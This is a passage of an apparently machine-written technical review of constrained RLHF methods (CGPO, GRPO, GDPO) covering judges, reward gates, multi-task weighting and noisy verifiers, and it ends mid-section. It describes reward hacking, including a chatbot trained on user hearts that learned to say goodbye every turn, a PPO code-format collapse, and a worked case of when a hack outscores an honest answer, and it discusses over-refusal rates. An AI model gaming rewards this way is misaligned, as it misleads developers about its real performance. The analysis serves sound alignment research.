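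The weight gives more influence to prompts where the policy does well against the baseline. If the best passing response to another prompt had a calibrated reward of only 0.1, the update toward it would be about a seventh as strong. CRRAFT never directly lowers a response's probability, so it can make a hack less likely only by making other responses more likely.

### When every response fails

The three optimisers differ most on prompts the policy can't yet solve. Suppose the batch also contains a harder problem and all four responses to it fail. The batch mean falls from 0.308 to 0.154, and CRPG pushes each of the four responses down by 0.154. The probability they lose goes to responses the policy didn't sample, which may be no better. Over many samples these pushes cancel out, so the hard problem adds noise to the update without teaching the policy how to solve it.

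When no response passes, CODPO skips the prompt because it has no response to prefer. (When every response passes, it rejects the one with the lowest score, so the pair becomes an ordinary preference.) When none passes, CRRAFT uses the baseline response if that passes all the judges, and otherwise skips the prompt too. A baseline has a calibrated reward of σ(0), or 0.5, so CRRAFT would train on it with that weight. The policy can learn from this if the baseline is a correct human-written solution. A baseline from the reference model is less likely to help, because the reference model probably fails on the same problems.

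Sampling more responses makes these cases rarer. If the policy passes 10% of the time on some prompt, all of its responses fail about 66% of the time with four samples and about 19% with 16. Adding judges makes these cases more common, since a response has to pass every judge.

A better starting policy also helps. Xu and colleagues ran 3,000 steps of DPO before CGPO. With CRPG, this warm-up gave better results than starting from the supervised model on every benchmark they tracked except GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Running DPO for 14,000 steps gave a stronger starting policy, but the final policy was no better, and several scores fell late in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that extensive DPO leaves a policy that explores too little. If so, a policy with a high initial pass rate can still produce too little variety for CGPO to learn from.

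### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Xu and colleagues state one theorem about CGPO. It covers CRPG and assumes that the policy with the highest average gated reward never fails a judge. It then states that, after t updates, two quantities are at most on the order of 1/poly(t):

- the difference in average gated reward between the best policy that meets the constraints and the current one
- the probability that the current policy gives a failing response

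1/poly(t) means that both shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by some power of t. The theorem gives neither the constant nor the power. If the bound fell with the square root of t, for example, reducing it tenfold would take 100 times as many updates. Xu and colleagues trained for 600 updates, but without the constant and the power, the theorem can't be used to predict how often their final policy should violate a constraint.

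The theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about the best policy. Suppose a policy can answer history questions briefly or in detail. Brief answers always pass the factuality judge and get a reward of 0.4. Detailed answers get 0.9 when they pass, but half of them contain an error that the policy can't predict. The average gated reward is 0.4 for brief answers and 0.45 for detailed ones, so the best policy answers in detail and violates the constraint half the time. The assumption rules this case out. It would be reasonable for a policy that could recognise its own errors, because that policy would avoid them.

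Even where the assumption holds, the theorem defines a violation by the judges' verdicts, so a policy could have no violations while giving wrong answers that the judges accept. The theorem also covers the update before Xu and colleagues add the KL factor. They refer to "a few mild assumptions" without listing them in the theorem, and their September 2024 paper contains no proof, so readers can't check what else the result depends on.

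### No setting for tolerated violations

Xu and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid tuning multipliers. Safe RLHF needs a limit, a starting multiplier and a learning rate for the multiplier, and a developer with seven constraints would need a multiplier for each. In CGPO, a developer adds a constraint to a task by adding a judge, and has nothing to tune except perhaps the judge's threshold.

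The drawback of this simplicity is that the developer can't set an acceptable violation rate. With a multiplier, a developer in the history example who tolerated errors in 5% of answers could set that as the limit, and the multiplier would rise until only about one answer in ten was detailed. In CGPO, the penalty for a violation is the reward a passing response would have earned, so the final violation rate depends on the baseline, the reward model and how well the policy can predict the verdicts. Changing a judge's threshold alters what counts as a violation, but doesn't set how often violations may occur.

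A method can keep a limit for each constraint without using multipliers. *CRPO* (2020), an earlier method co-developed by Tengyu Xu, the first author of the CGPO paper, checks whether any constraint's average cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance. If so, the next update reduces that cost; otherwise, it increases the reward. The developer again has to choose the limits.

### Several rewards under GRPO

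Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Like CGPO, it samples several responses per prompt. It then converts each reward r into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update pushes that response up or down:

A = ( r − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

PPO uses a second network to predict rewards. GRPO replaces that network with the mean reward of the group, which consists of all the responses to one prompt.

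A gate fits easily into GRPO because the gated reward is still one number. The four responses in the example have gated rewards of 0, 0.731, 0.5 and 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of −0.84, +1.15, +0.52 and −0.84. If every response to a prompt fails, all the rewards equal the group mean and the prompt has no effect.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO magnify a trivial difference between two acceptable responses until it counts as much as a violation. If one response fails and the other passes with a reward of 0.7, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If both pass, with rewards of 0.70 and 0.71, the advantages are the same. The division also helps by preventing a strong baseline from weakening the gate. A lone passing response among failures gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.047 or 0.9.

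With several rewards, the usual approach is to add them up and then calculate the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose two judges check a pair of responses and each pass is worth one point. If the first response passes neither judge and the second passes one, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second passes both, the advantages are the same, even though the gap between the two total rewards has doubled.

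In a weighted sum of rewards, the reward that varies most has the most influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music notation into programs, points out this problem for GRPO. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a policy learned to call external software tools. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, while the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1.

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, optionally weighted, instead of adding the rewards first. It then normalises the totals across the whole batch so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before that last step, a response paired with one that passes neither judge gets an advantage of +1.41 if it passes both judges and +0.71 if it passes only one.

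Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from groups in which every response has the same total reward, but their example doesn't show this. In it, three responses each earn one point, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so they add up to zero for each response, although the paper says they are non-zero. With two pass/fail rewards and equal weights, this happens whenever the totals are equal. Unequal weights or a third reward can make the sums non-zero.

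The tie matters for safety because GDPO with equal weights scores a helpful but unsafe response the same as a safe but unhelpful one. CGPO's gate favours the safe response, since the unsafe one gets no reward. However, GDPO can score a response that fails one judge differently from one that fails five, while the gate treats them the same.

In the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times each with GRPO and GDPO. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change some developers have adopted for other reasons. Accuracy barely changed, at 29.3%, but none of the responses had the correct format. Other researchers have since used GDPO, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search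 and Explicit Merging* (2026).

### Gates and limits under GRPO

GDPO's total is still a weighted sum, and the weights may not control which goal the policy prioritizes when one is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. The policy can learn to shorten its answers much faster than it can learn mathematics. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B policy exceeded the limit on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

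They then added a gate, so that a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. Without the gate, a short wrong answer and a long right answer each earn one point when the weights are equal. With it, they earn zero and one, and a short right answer earns two. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
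| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate moved both methods in the intended direction, towards accuracy and away from brevity, but the gains are uncertain. GDPO's improvement of 4.6 points on the 2024 AIME amounts to about 1.4 problems, because the test has only 30. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

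A gate worked badly in an experiment on driving. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score is zero if the plan breaks any of four rules, such as causing a collision or leaving the drivable area, and otherwise depends on progress and comfort. They compared training directly on this gated score with training under limits, using multipliers and a target of 99% compliance on three of the rules. (The policy almost never broke the fourth, on traffic lights.)

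| Training | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Gate, GRPO | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Gate, PPO | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| Limits, GRPO, rewards added first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Limits, GRPO, separate advantages | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Limits, PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training on the benchmark's own score made that score worse. With GRPO and the gate, the policy made more progress along the route but caused more collisions. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gate removing all other information whenever a plan breaks a rule. GRPO's division may have contributed, since it would magnify small differences in progress among plans that all obey the rules. The division can't be the whole explanation, because the gate also failed with PPO. Driving is very different from answering prompts, and CGPO uses neither of these optimisers,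 so the result is more useful as a caution about gates than as a test of CGPO.

The table also shows why the order of operations matters for multipliers. If GRPO adds the rewards and penalties first, the effective weight on a constraint is

λ · ( standard deviation of its cost ) / ( standard deviation of the total )

so changing one multiplier also alters the effective weights of the reward and every other constraint. In the driving runs that added first, the drivable-area constraint had nearly the largest multiplier possible and still missed its target, while progress kept increasing. With separate advantages, the constraint responded within about 1,000 steps.

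Calculating separate advantages also gives rare violations more weight. If one response in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 3.75, compared with 0.97 for each violating response when half the group breaks it. This is useful for a constraint that the policy should almost never violate, but it also amplifies the effect of a judge's occasional false rejection.

Girgis and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K, where they maximised brevity subject to constraints on correctness, format and whole-number answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method answered 88.7% of problems correctly in an average of 257 tokens. GDPO's answers were shorter, at 127 tokens, but at the expense of correctness, which was 76.8%. If they ran GDPO without a gate on the length reward, adding one might have narrowed the gap. PPO with multipliers reached 89.1% in 328 tokens, so the advantage over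 GDPO probably comes from the constraints rather than from anything specific to GRPO.

Setting a limit didn't ensure that the policy met it. On the real driving scenes, the best GRPO policy stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time and avoided causing collisions 95.7% of the time, against a target of 99% for both.

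## Combining tasks and reading the trade-offs

CGPO's basic procedure trains the policy on one kind of prompt, with one reward model and one set of judges. A general assistant needs several sets of judges, because unit tests can't check a conversation and a refusal is right for some prompts and wrong for others. Xu and colleagues therefore sort prompts into tasks, calculate a separate update for each task and add the updates together.

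### One update from several tasks

Developers can sort the prompts as they collect them, or have a language model do it from a definition of each task. Every prompt belongs to exactly one task. Each task has its own reward model, judges, batch size, KL limit and number of samples per prompt. At every step, CGPO calculates a gradient g for each task, which is the change in the parameters that would most improve that task, and then updates the policy:

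θ_new = θ + α · ( ρ₁g₁ + ρ₂g₂ + … )

Here α is the learning rate and each ρ is the weight on one task.

The KL limit and the number of samples depend on how precise the judges are. For mathematics, code and format instructions, Xu and colleagues use a looser limit and more samples, because the policy may need many attempts to find a correct answer and a program will catch the wrong ones. For general chat, where the judges are less precise, they use a tighter limit and fewer samples.

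"The Perfect Blend" objects to weighted sums of rewards because they apply the same weights to every prompt. Giving helpfulness 90% of the weight may work well for ordinary questions but reward risky answers to dangerous ones. In CGPO, the paper's method, the safety reward model never scores solutions to mathematics problems, so it can't distort their rewards.

The tasks still share one set of parameters, so their gradients can conflict. Suppose a single parameter controls how readily the policy refuses. The harmful-prompt task pushes it up by 0.3 and the chat task pushes it down by 0.2. With weights of 0.5 each, the parameter rises by 0.05 and the policy refuses more often on both kinds of prompt. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the pushes cancel out. A policy with enough capacity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart could improve on both, and Xu and colleagues accept that a large enough model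 could reach the best result on every task. Until a policy can do that, the weights determine how much it gives up on one task to improve on another.

The developer sets these weights by hand. Xu and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work, although they claim in their abstract that CGPO doesn't need extensive tuning. Five tasks require 20 settings, because each task needs a weight, a batch size, a KL limit and a number of samples. As with weighted rewards, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a task whose rewards vary more will usually move the parameters more.

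### Prompts that fit two tasks

Some prompts are both useful and risky, and CGPO has to assign each of them to one task or the other. One of Xu and colleagues' examples asks which little-known dangers could kill a person instantly. Either a worried parent or someone planning a murder might ask this.

If the developer assigns the prompt to the general chat task, the helpfulness model supplies the reward and a judge checks for needless refusals. The safety judge covers only the harmful-intent task, so a response that explained how to poison someone could receive the full reward. If the developer assigns the prompt to the harmful-intent task, only the safety model supplies the reward. A flat refusal would pass the safety judge and might well score highly.

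Llama 2's gate partly guarded against such mistakes by switching to the safety reward whenever the response itself looked unsafe. CGPO could do something similar with a sixth task for ambiguous prompts, using the helpfulness model for the reward and the safety judge as the gate. Xu and colleagues don't report testing this. The sixth task would also depend on recognising ambiguous prompts, and Mu and colleagues' experience at OpenAI suggests that automatic sorting makes many errors.

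The two responses that Xu and colleagues show for this prompt also illustrate why the reward model isn't enough on its own. Both answer the question. Xu and colleagues label the one with warnings about context and rarity as better, but the reward model scored it −0.44 and the plain list 0.37. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that people would prefer the plain list about 69% of the time.

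### The experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the whole system on Llama 3.0 70B with five tasks and three reward models.

| Task | Prompts | Reward model | Judge specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Conversations, trivia, science questions | Helpfulness | Factuality |
| Following instructions | Synthetic prompts with format rules | Helpfulness | Format rules |
| Mathematics and code | School and competition problems | Helpfulness | Answers and unit tests |
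| Engagement | Real user prompts | Engagement | None |
| Harmful intent | Adversarial prompts | Safety | Safety |

Two more judges, one for false refusals and one for style, each cover two tasks. The paper lists the style judge in its setup but never describes how it works. Three tasks share a helpfulness model because good performance on one tends to go with good performance on the others. The engagement model was trained using a classifier that predicts whether a user will approve of a response.

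CGPO was run for 600 updates with each of its three optimisers and compared with two baselines. The baselines were a longer run of DPO and a 600-update run of PPO that used a single reward model trained on all the preference data combined.

The PPO comparison changes many things at once. CGPO had separate reward models, calibrated rewards, judges and settings tailored to each task. Its judges also had access to true answers and unit tests, which the PPO run never used. The PPO run used a reward model trained on merged data, but when Xu and colleagues argue for CGPO, they criticise a different method, a weighted sum of separate reward models, which their experiment never tests.

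The table gives the main results in percent. "Start" is the policy after the DPO warm-up, from which PPO and the three CGPO runs began.

| Measure | Start | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
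| GSM8K | 88 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| ARC Challenge | 84 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| Engagement | 59 | 71 | 81 | 81 | 72 | 79 |
| Safety violation rate | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusal rate | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, HumanEval tests programming, and ARC Challenge tests school science. Higher scores are better except in the last two rows.

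CRPG and CRRAFT did well overall, but Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that both beat DPO and PPO on every benchmark. CRPG had the highest safety violation rate of all. CRRAFT scored nine points below PPO on engagement and two points below DPO on HumanEval with four examples. CODPO did worse, scoring below its starting point on Arena-Hard and IFEval.

The abstract claims a 7.4% gain over PPO on AlpacaEval-2, but in the table CRPG leads PPO by 1.1 points and CRRAFT leads it by 18.4. The abstract's other gains match the table, but they combine the best results of different optimisers, so a developer who trains one policy would not get all of them. The 12.5 points on Arena-Hard come from CRRAFT, while the 5 points on HumanEval and 2 points on ARC come from CRPG.

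The choice of optimiser made a large difference in chat. CRRAFT beat CRPG by 17.3 points on AlpacaEval-2 with the same prompts, reward models and judges. CRPG's lead over PPO on that benchmark is small enough to be due to chance, since a score near 25% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### Trading violations for refusals

The last two rows of the table give each policy a pair of error rates. Writing the safety violation rate first, the pairs are:

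- CRPG: (5%, 4%)
- CRRAFT: (2%, 12%)
- CODPO: (1%, 24%)
- PPO: (3%, 12%)
- DPO: (2%, 17%)

CRRAFT dominates PPO, with fewer violations and an equal rate of false refusals. It also dominates DPO, with an equal rate of violations and fewer false refusals. None of the three CGPO policies dominates another. CRRAFT's violation rate is 3 points lower than CRPG's, but its false refusal rate is 8 points higher. CODPO's violation rate is only 1 point lower than CRRAFT's, and its false refusal rate is 12 points higher.

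Which method a developer should prefer depends on how bad a violation is compared with a false refusal. Suppose a violation counts as k false refusals and the policy receives equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless but suspicious-looking ones. The weighted error totals are then proportional to 5k + 4 for CRPG, 2k + 12 for CRRAFT and k + 24 for CODPO. CRPG has the lowest total when k is below about 2.7, CODPO when k is above 12, and CRRAFT in between. If these harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 100 to 1, the thresholds rise to about 267 and 1,200, so a developer with the same k might switch to CRPG.

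Some of the differences behind this frontier are small. Xu and colleagues round violation rates to whole percentages and report neither the number of test prompts nor an error margin. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the difference between 2% and 3% would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, so CRRAFT's advantage over PPO is uncertain. The difference between CRPG and CODPO is much larger.

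### The claim of Pareto optimality

Xu and colleagues write that CGPO reaches a Pareto-optimal point across an extremely large number of objectives. They can't show this with the policies they trained, because they never varied the task weights to see what else was attainable. For example, doubling the weight on harmful prompts in the CRPG run might have cut violations without adding many refusals, in which case the reported CRPG policy wasn't optimal. They also don't report their task weights, KL limits or numbers of samples, so another group would have to guess these settings to try to reproduce the frontier.

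The weaker claim that none of the other tested policies dominates CGPO's is true, but it is not very informative with so many measures. The full results cover seven policies on 15 measures, and six of the seven are undominated across all 15. The exception is the original supervised model, which CRRAFT dominates. PPO is undominated because it beats CRRAFT on engagement and CRPG on violations. DPO is undominated because of small leads, such as those in programming with examples, and the starting policy because of a one-point lead on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

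Adding measures makes it harder for one policy to dominate another, because a policy that leads on even one measure, however narrowly, is not dominated. A developer comparing policies on many benchmarks should decide in advance which few matter and how large a difference counts. *The Perfect Blend* gives good evidence that CGPO improves several important scores, but its frontier is based on one run per optimiser.

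### The programming collapse

PPO's score on HumanEval fell from 15% to 0.6%, or one of its 164 problems. On MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, it fell from 51% to 0.2%. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking, and it is their most striking evidence against training without judges.

PPO's policy could still program, however. With four worked examples in the prompt, the policy solved 66% of HumanEval, only slightly less than at the start, and its score on MBPP rose from 57% to 62%. It had probably stopped presenting code in a form that the test could extract and run, and the examples corrected this. Xu and colleagues show no outputs from the collapsed policy, so this explanation is an inference.

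The same reasoning applies to CGPO's gains. CRPG raised HumanEval from 15% to 76% without examples but only from 70% to 71% with them. The supervised model had scored 9% without examples and 62% with them, so much of the problem existed before any reinforcement learning. CGPO's code judge fails any response whose code it can't find, which probably taught the policy to present its code properly, although DPO reached 59% without any judge. Presenting code properly is useful because users rarely supply four worked examples, but it is a much smaller achievement than a fivefold gain in programming ability.

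An ablation gives cleaner evidence that the judges help. Xu and colleagues repeated the CRPG run without judges and changed nothing else. After about 180 steps, scores on both programming tests without examples began to collapse, as they had under PPO. Scores in mathematics and in programming with examples still rose, but less than with judges.

Only the judges changed, so their absence must have caused the difference, apart from chance variation between single runs. Separate reward models, calibrated rewards and the KL factor were all still in place and didn't prevent the collapse, so they can't explain CGPO's success on their own.

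But the ablation covers only mathematics and programming, where the judges are programs that check responses against true answers or unit tests. Xu and colleagues don't report what removing the judges did to safety violations, false refusals or factual accuracy, so the experiment provides no separate evidence for the language model judges. It also removes both the gate and the judges' information, so an ordinary reward for passing the unit tests might have prevented the collapse just as well.

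### Tests that resemble the training

Some of the evaluations are close to what the policies trained on. The engagement score comes from the same classifier that labelled the engagement reward model's training data, and the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. A high engagement score therefore shows that the policy learned to produce responses that the classifier scores highly, but not that people would want to use the policy more.

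For safety, Xu and colleagues trained against Llama Guard 2 and measured violations with a classifier similar to Llama Guard. If both classifiers overlook the same kind of harm, a policy can learn to produce it without raising its measured violation rate. The test for false refusals also resembled the training setup. Training included prompts from XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which also inspired the test set, and a fine-tuned classifier detected refusals in both. CRPG's false refusal rate fell from 16% to 4%, but the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar prompts.

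The policies also trained on ARC questions, with a judge that had the true answers. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those questions from the ARC evaluation. For mathematics, they list the training portions of MATH and GSM8K, which is standard practice.

AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard are more independent tests because their judges were not used in training. CRRAFT's large gains on them are therefore harder to explain as overfitting to a training signal, although language model judges have their own biases.

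### CGPO outside the original paper

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, repeats the claim that CGPO reaches a Pareto-optimal trade-off, but it includes no new experiment and so adds no evidence for the claim.

TRL, Hugging Face's open library for training language models, now includes part of CGPO. A contributor, gaetanlop, proposed adding the mixture of judges, with safety and factuality judges modelled on CGPO's. He left out the mathematics and code judges because he thought they were too task-specific for a general library. The ablation supports these judges best, but developers who want them have to write their own.

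Hugging Face released AllTrueJudge, which combines the verdicts of several pass/fail judges, in version 0.13.0 of its library. Version 1.0 moved all the library's judges to an experimental module that may change at any time, according to Hugging Face's *Judges* page.

GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them, is easier to use. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* shows that a developer can switch it on in the library's GRPO trainer with one setting, though the developer still supplies the weights. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses GDPO as the base algorithm for training a language model judge on several rewards. A developer can also build a gate in the GRPO trainer by writing one reward function that runs every judge and returns zero if any of them fails the response.

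### Varying a weight with real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study by Meta researchers, did vary a task weight and tested the resulting policies on users of the company's chatbot. The researchers wanted to train on what users like instead of relying only on paid annotators. Eight of the 11 authors had also worked on CGPO.

Users of Meta AI can react to a response with a heart, and about one response in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot, though this doesn't show that earning more hearts would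 make people stay.

They started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B and trained it with CRRAFT on three tasks: helpfulness, safety and hearts. They call the method a variant of CGPO's mixture of judges, but each task has a reward model and its own prompts, and they describe no pass/fail judges. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Because the weights weren't rescaled to add up to one, raising the weight on hearts also reduced the relative influence of the other two tasks. With hearts at 0.3, safety's share of the total weight fell from 30% to about 23%.

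Each policy then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The hearts column comes from this live test, and the helpfulness score and the last two columns come from fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses with "bye" | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% | 14.9% |
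| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% | 14.6% |

The 28% gain is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%, but it is small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%. That is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but one person who likes giving hearts may send many prompts.

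Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentage changes aren't meaningful for a reward score without a natural zero. Differences in points are easier to interpret. If a drop of 0.25 points applied to a typical prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people prefer the original policy's response about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss.

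The policies mostly became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. They also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both policies trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

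The farewells probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. If a message with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, the rise in such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. Meta's measured goal therefore improved with real users, even though the policy's more frequent farewells made some conversations worse.

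Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, but the share of responses containing "bye" had already nearly tripled at 0.1. The smaller weight therefore reduced the problem without removing it.

The safety results show how a reward can affect behaviour that another task is supposed to control. The hearts model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward them. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety task to counter the bias. That task used different prompts, however, and therefore didn't correct the reward for unsafe answers to ordinary user prompts. Violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% at the lower weight and stayed there at the higher one. Without error margins, it is hard to tell whether the rise is real. (These rates come from a different test than CGPO's, so the two studies' figures aren't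 comparable.)

Han and colleagues limited the hacking by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one, which is the kind of manual tuning that CGPO was meant to reduce. As a better solution, they suggest training for hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. A helpfulness model should give a goodbye a high score when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a conversation. They didn't test this approach, and a developer would first have to decide what counts as a high score. One possible rule, based on CGPO's calibrated reward, is to count hearts only when a response has at least an even chance of beating a fixed baseline on helpfulness.

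## What wrong verdicts do to training

Every judge sometimes passes a bad response or fails a good one. The damage depends less on how often these errors occur than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it is equally likely to affect any of the responses that are equally correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the prompt or the response, such as the format or a particular word.

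Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can compare the verdicts with the truth. They call the judges verifiers and the training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy usually receives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no reward model.

### How random errors slow learning

Suppose a judge passes a share a of good responses (its true acceptance rate) and a share f of bad ones (its false acceptance rate), and a share g of the policy's responses are good. The average reward is g·a + (1 − g)·f. An update pushes each response up or down by the difference between its reward and this average, so the average pushes are

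good responses: a − [ g·a + (1 − g)·f ] = (1 − g)(a − f)

bad responses: f − [ g·a + (1 − g)·f ] = −g(a − f)

With a perfect judge, a is 1 and f is 0, so the pushes are 1 − g and −g. Random errors multiply both by a − f. If half the responses are good and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, the pushes are +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. Good responses still gain probability, but only 70% as fast. If a − f is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is negative, training favours bad responses.

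Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same factor for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The untrained policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs, the results were:

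| Good responses failed | Bad responses passed | a − f | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The policy improved whenever a − f was clearly positive and got worse when it was negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. Their runs support the claim about speed but, as the paper acknowledges, were too short to show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

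In the two rows at 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can explain this. When only 15% of responses are good, the judge with false rejections gives rewards a standard deviation of about 0.21, so good responses score about 1.4 (0.3 / 0.21) above bad ones on average. With the judge that makes false acceptances, the standard deviation is about 0.44 and the gap is only 0.7. The order reverses once the policy gets most answers right. At 90% good responses, the gap is 0.7 with false rejections and 1.8 with false acceptances. Rad and colleagues cite their formulas for late training in support of the result, but those formulas imply the opposite.

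Other experiments found that training tolerates a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Qwen3 8B stayed within one percentage point of the clean result on simple Python problems at noise levels of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the verdicts on 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% were reversed. At that level a − f is still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning, so a developer can't rely on the formula alone.

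If the developer knows a and f, replacing each verdict r with (r − f) / (a − f) restores the full signal on average. With a at 90% and f at 20%, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29, which average 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two corrections based on the error rates and reports that both helped with artificial and real errors. It also added an appeals step that estimates the false rejection rate during training. Egashira and colleagues point out that such a correction in effect changes the learning rate. It therefore can't repair systematic errors.

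### When the policy can cause the error

Suppose that, under CGPO's gate, an honest answer has a calibrated reward of 0.7 and the judge passes it 90% of the time. Since failures earn nothing, it earns 0.63 on average. A hack that impresses the reward model would earn 0.95 if it passed. It beats the honest answer whenever

0.95 · p > 0.63

where p is the probability that the judge accepts the hack. The threshold is about 66%. A judge that catches the hack half the time makes it unprofitable, but a judge that catches it a quarter of the time does not.

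A low average error rate gives little protection. Suppose the judge always accepts the hack, but the hack makes up only one in 1,000 of the policy's responses before training. A developer who labels 1,000 responses will find about one example. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the hack against the honest answer by exp( 0.32 / τ ), where 0.32 is the hack's lead in average reward. With τ = 0.1, the hack's share rises from 0.1% to 2.4%. With τ = 0.05 it rises to 38%, and with τ = 0.02 nearly all responses are hacks. The false acceptance rate measured before training no longer applies, because the policy has changed.

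Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding deliberate errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where they could track both the flawed reward and the true accuracy.

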